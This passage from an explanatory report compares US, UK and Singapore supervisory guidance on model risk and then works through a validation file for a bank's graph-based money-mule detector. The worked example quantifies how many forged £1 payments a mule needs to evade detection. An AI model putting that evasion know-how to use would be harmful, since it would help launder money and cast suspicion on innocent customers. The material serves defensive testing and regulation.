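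The guidance's definition of a model is broad enough to include detectors of fraud and money laundering, although the guidance mentions neither. The definition covers complex quantitative methods that use statistical, economic or financial theory, and excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules. A graph network trained to find money mules therefore counts as a model, but a rule that flags every account with more than 30 new payers in a week does not, even though both could flag the same customer.

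The guidance also excludes generative AI, though it covers other machine learning. If an American bank copied the system at OCBC in Singapore, the guidance would cover the boosted trees that rank customers but not the language model that writes explanations for analysts. In April the agencies said they would soon ask banks for information about their use of AI, including generative AI.

A money-laundering detector should receive fairly strict treatment under this approach, because the agencies generally consider models that help meet regulatory requirements riskier than others and expect closer oversight of models that affect large portfolios. But the guidance doesn't mention adversarial manipulation, and a bank could follow all of it without testing its models against forged connections.

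### The United Kingdom

Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published its own expectations in *SS1/23* (2023). They took effect in May 2024 and apply to banks, building societies and some investment firms that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. The five principles cover identifying and classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and what to do when a model performs badly.

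The limit on scope leaves out many smaller lenders. According to KPMG (2023), the PRA narrowed the scope to keep the burden proportionate while it defined which smaller firms will have simpler rules. But smaller lenders may have the strongest reason to use connections, since they often serve people with thin credit files and have less lending history of their own.

The principles apply to more than the capital models of a bank within scope. An article published by UK Finance, the industry's trade body, reports that Bank of England staff confirmed this to its author. A large bank should therefore include its fraud and money-laundering detectors in its model inventory and validate them. None of the five principles deals specifically with attacks on models, so a bank would have to treat forged connections as one of the weaknesses its ordinary tests are supposed to find.

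An April 2026 amendment brought stress-testing models under SS1/23 (Lagan, *Stress-testing models face greater scrutiny under SS1/23*). Stress testing here means estimating how a bank would cope with a recession or a market crash. It does not cover an applicant who forges connections by paying three strangers.

Payment companies and many non-bank lenders answer to a different supervisor, the Financial Conduct Authority. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, it has made no new rules for AI and relies on existing ones, such as the requirement that firms seek good outcomes for consumers. The authority had indicated that it would publish examples of good and bad practice by the end of 2026.

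### Singapore

Singapore's text is the broadest of the three. Its central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), issued final guidelines on 7 October 2026 that apply to all financial institutions, including insurers and payment firms, and to all forms of AI, including graph networks. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) reports that firms may adapt their approach to their own level of risk.

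Financial firms in Singapore have until 7 October 2027 to comply with Sections 3 and 4 of the MAS guidelines on AI risk management, and until 7 October 2028 to comply with Sections 5 and 6 (Tan, 2026, *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore’s financial sector*). According to the timeline in Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*, the earlier date covers oversight and risk management systems, and the later one covers staff capability and controls over a model's life cycle. Those controls include testing, which is the part of the guidelines that matters most for forged connections.

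A financial firm in Singapore remains responsible for AI that it buys, according to the headline of CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026). An insurer there could not excuse missing a fraud gang by saying that another company had built the detector.

The central bank came closer than the American agencies to naming attacks. According to the technology site Techgoondu (2025), its 2025 draft listed data poisoning and prompt injection (hiding instructions in text that a language model reads) among the risks of generative AI, where the concern is a corrupted answer. But a money mule who sends £1 to each of 30 honest customers poisons a payment graph in much the same way if the bank later trains a model on those payments.

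| | United States | United Kingdom | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it covers | Banks, mainly those with over $30 billion in assets | Banks and similar firms that use their own capital models | All financial institutions |
| Fraud and laundering models | Covered by the general definition | Covered at firms within scope | Covered, as all AI is |
| Adversarial manipulation | Not named | No separate principle | The draft named data poisoning, for generative AI |
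| Force | Not enforceable | Supervisory expectation | Supervisory expectation, in stages from October 2027 |

### Technical standards for testing attacks

The People's Bank of China addressed attacks more specifically than this guidance does in JR/T 0221-2021, its March 2021 standard for evaluating AI algorithms in finance. The standard covers security, explainability, accuracy and performance, and its security section includes how well an algorithm withstands attacks. The "T" in its number marks it as recommended rather than mandatory. Financial authorities still rarely treat resistance to attack as something to evaluate separately, and usually leave it to a bank's general testing.

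In 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a revised taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, AI 100-2. It sorts attacks by the attacker's goal, knowledge and capabilities, and includes the evasion and poisoning attacks described earlier. A bank can use the taxonomy to specify which attacks it tested. For example, it could describe a mule's small payments to honest customers as a black-box evasion attack.

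The NIST taxonomy is voluntary and mainly defines terms. It doesn't specify whether a bank's detector should withstand three forged payments or 300. That depends on what a forged payment costs and what a criminal gains by escaping detection, both of which the bank has to work out for itself.

### What firms do in practice

Supervisors have looked at how banks manage AI, but there is little in the results about forged connections. In December 2024, Singapore's central bank published recommendations on managing the risks of AI models, based on a review of selected banks, according to the legal news service Mondaq. The PRA has since held roundtable meetings with firms about machine learning under SS1/23. Supervisors can learn about firms' difficulties from such meetings, but not how common a practice is.

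In March 2026, MAS released a toolkit that gives a more detailed look at current practice, developed with 24 banks, insurers and other firms. Rajah & Tann Asia's *Best Practices for AI Governance and Risk Management* describes a handbook with practical guidance and case studies from the participating institutions. Firms that volunteer to write a handbook are likely to be better at managing AI than the rest, and they choose which of their own cases to present. The toolkit can therefore show what a careful firm is able to do, but not how many firms test their detectors against attacks.

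A supervisor could get that number with a short questionnaire asking each firm whether it has ever added false edges to the data of a live model, how many it added, and how many flagged accounts the model then stopped flagging. These questions need no new law, and a firm that had never run the test would at least learn that it is possible.

### A validation file for a mule detector

Suppose a large British bank within the scope of SS1/23 uses a graph network to detect money mules. Each week the model ranks a million customers, and analysts check the top 500. The numbers in this example are invented, but a bank could replace them all with figures from its own records.

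#### Where the edges come from and what they cost

The detector uses three types of edge: payments from the bank's ledger, shared devices from its app's login records, and shared addresses from its customer files. The model's documentation should also note who can create each type, because accurate data can still contain connections made to mislead the detector. For example, the ledger correctly records a £1 payment to a stranger even if the sender made it only to create a link between the two accounts.

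A mule can look more like an honest customer by making payments, at a cost of £1 for each new recipient. An edge from a shared device is harder to create, because the mule would need to log in on an honest customer's phone. However, mules are more likely to want to avoid device edges, which connect them to each other, and they can do so by buying a second phone for perhaps £80. To create an address link, a mule would need to get a false address past the bank's checks.

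These costs allow the bank to express the attacker's budget in money. If a mule has $B$ pounds to spend and a link costs $c$ pounds, the largest number of links to test is

$$k_{\max} = \frac{B}{c}$$

Suppose a mule keeps £300 of the money that passes through the account. Spending more than that on disguise would make the crime unprofitable, so $B$ is 300. At £1 per link, the mule can afford 300 links. If the model ignores payments below £10, the mule can afford only 30. The bank should subtract any money the recipient sends back before it applies this minimum.

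#### Performance under attack

The validators take 200 confirmed mules from past data and add payments from each of them to randomly chosen honest customers, without deleting any existing payments. Then they run the detector again and count how many of the 200 are still among the 500 accounts that analysts would check. They repeat the test on the bank's fallback model, a set of boosted trees that uses each account's own data.

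| Links added per mule | Cost at £1 each | Cost at £10 each | Mules found by the graph network | Mules found by the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | £0 | £0 | 150 | 105 |
| 10 | £10 | £100 | 128 | 104 |
| 30 | £30 | £300 | 96 | 101 |
| 100 | £100 | £1,000 | 41 | 97 |

Without an attack, the graph network finds 45 more mules than the trees, but with 30 forged links per mule it finds five fewer. Cancelling the network's advantage costs a tenth of what the mule earns at £1 per link, which is a serious weakness, and everything the mule earns at £10 per link. Raising the minimum payment to £10 therefore looks worthwhile, but the bank would have to retrain the network and repeat the test, since small payments also contain real information about mules.

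Forged connections also make the tree-based models perform slightly worse, because the extra payments change an account's own totals. A bank that assumed its fallback model was immune would have missed this.

Random recipients are the easiest version of the test. The validators should also test a simulated mule that knows about the £10 minimum and chooses the recipients who lower the score most. They should check the recipients' scores as well. In the test with 30 links, 200 mules make 6,000 payments to honest customers, each of whom now has a link to a mule. If some of these customers enter the top 500, the attack also wastes analysts' time and casts suspicion on people who only received £1.

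#### Watching for sudden new links

The obvious way to monitor customers is to count each one's new payment partners. Suppose customers gain two a week on average, and the bank raises an alarm at eight. If new partners arrived independently at that steady rate, about 0.11% of customers would reach eight in any week by chance. That is roughly 1,100 alarms a week among a million customers, more than twice what the analysts can check. Real payments come in bursts around events such as holidays and house moves, so the true number would probably be higher.

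It makes more sense to look for new links that improve a score. For each account $v$, the bank can calculate the score twice:

$$g_v = s_v(\text{links over 90 days old}) - s_v(\text{all links})$$

A mule who scores 0.9 on old links and 0.4 on all links has a gain of 0.5. Analysts could check the 50 accounts with the largest gains each week, even though the detector no longer ranks them near the top. Some will belong to honest people who have just changed jobs. The check also misses a mule who waits 90 days before moving any criminal money, but waiting delays the laundering, and the account may attract attention for other reasons in the meantime.

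#### The fallback

The bank should decide in advance when to stop relying on the graph. It might switch to the trees if analysts confirm forged links in more than five of the 50 accounts in one week. On ordinary data this would miss more mules, since the trees find 105 of the 200 and the graph model finds 150. A less drastic option is to drop the payment edges and keep the device and address edges, but the bank would need a tested version of that model ready.

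This table shows how far the bank's supervisor expects each item. "Required" means that the general activity is an express expectation in SS1/23. "Implied" means that the item follows from a broader expectation, and "good practice" means that a bank could reasonably leave it out.

| Item | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Source of each edge type | Required | Developers must test the data a model uses |
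| Cost of forging each type | Good practice | No expectation about an attacker's costs |
| Budget tested | Good practice | No expectation about attack size |
| Performance on ordinary data | Required | Part of development and validation |
| Performance under attack | Implied | Tests should reveal a model's weaknesses |
| Monitoring for sudden new links | Implied | Monitoring is expected, but not of links in particular |
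| Fallback | Required | Banks need a policy for models that underperform |

The requirement for a fallback is broader than the example suggests. According to KPMG, the PRA expects banks to have policies and procedures for mitigating risk when a model underperforms, which could also include adjusting the scores by hand or restricting their use. In the United States, none of the items would be strictly required, although the guidance discusses data, testing and monitoring as sound practice.

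The attack test is meaningful only if it includes the two items marked as good practice, a cost and a budget. Without them, a bank could add one link per mule, find that the detector still works and report that it had tested the model under attack.

### Whether publishing the tests helps fraudsters

A bank might object that a file like this would help criminals. It lists the connections the detector uses, what they cost to forge and how many are enough to fool it, and it could leak even if the bank keeps it internal. The Nairobi experiment supports this worry, since the ordinary formula became less accurate once participants could see it.

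Most of this objection concerns publication, which none of the three supervisors asks for. The validators, the supervisor and the team that runs the detector need the file, and the bank can restrict access to them. It can also store the list of edge types separately from the results. The file could still leak, but without testing, the detector would have the same weakness and the bank wouldn't know how serious it was.

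Keeping a model secret also protects it less than banks might hope. Hiding the weights did not protect the plain graph network in the insurance experiment, although that attacker knew the whole claims graph. A real criminal who controls many accounts can learn a lot by watching which ones the bank freezes. If a detector works only while nobody knows that it counts £1 payments, the bank should fix the payment rule first.

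Publishing each bank's exact results would be a mistake. If a table showed that 30 forged links cost £30 at one bank and £300 at another, mules would know where to open accounts. A supervisor could instead collect the results, tell each bank privately how it compares, and publish only the test method and the overall range. Researchers would then learn whether forged connections are a serious problem for live detectors, which they now have to guess from experiments on synthetic payments and data from unnamed insurers.
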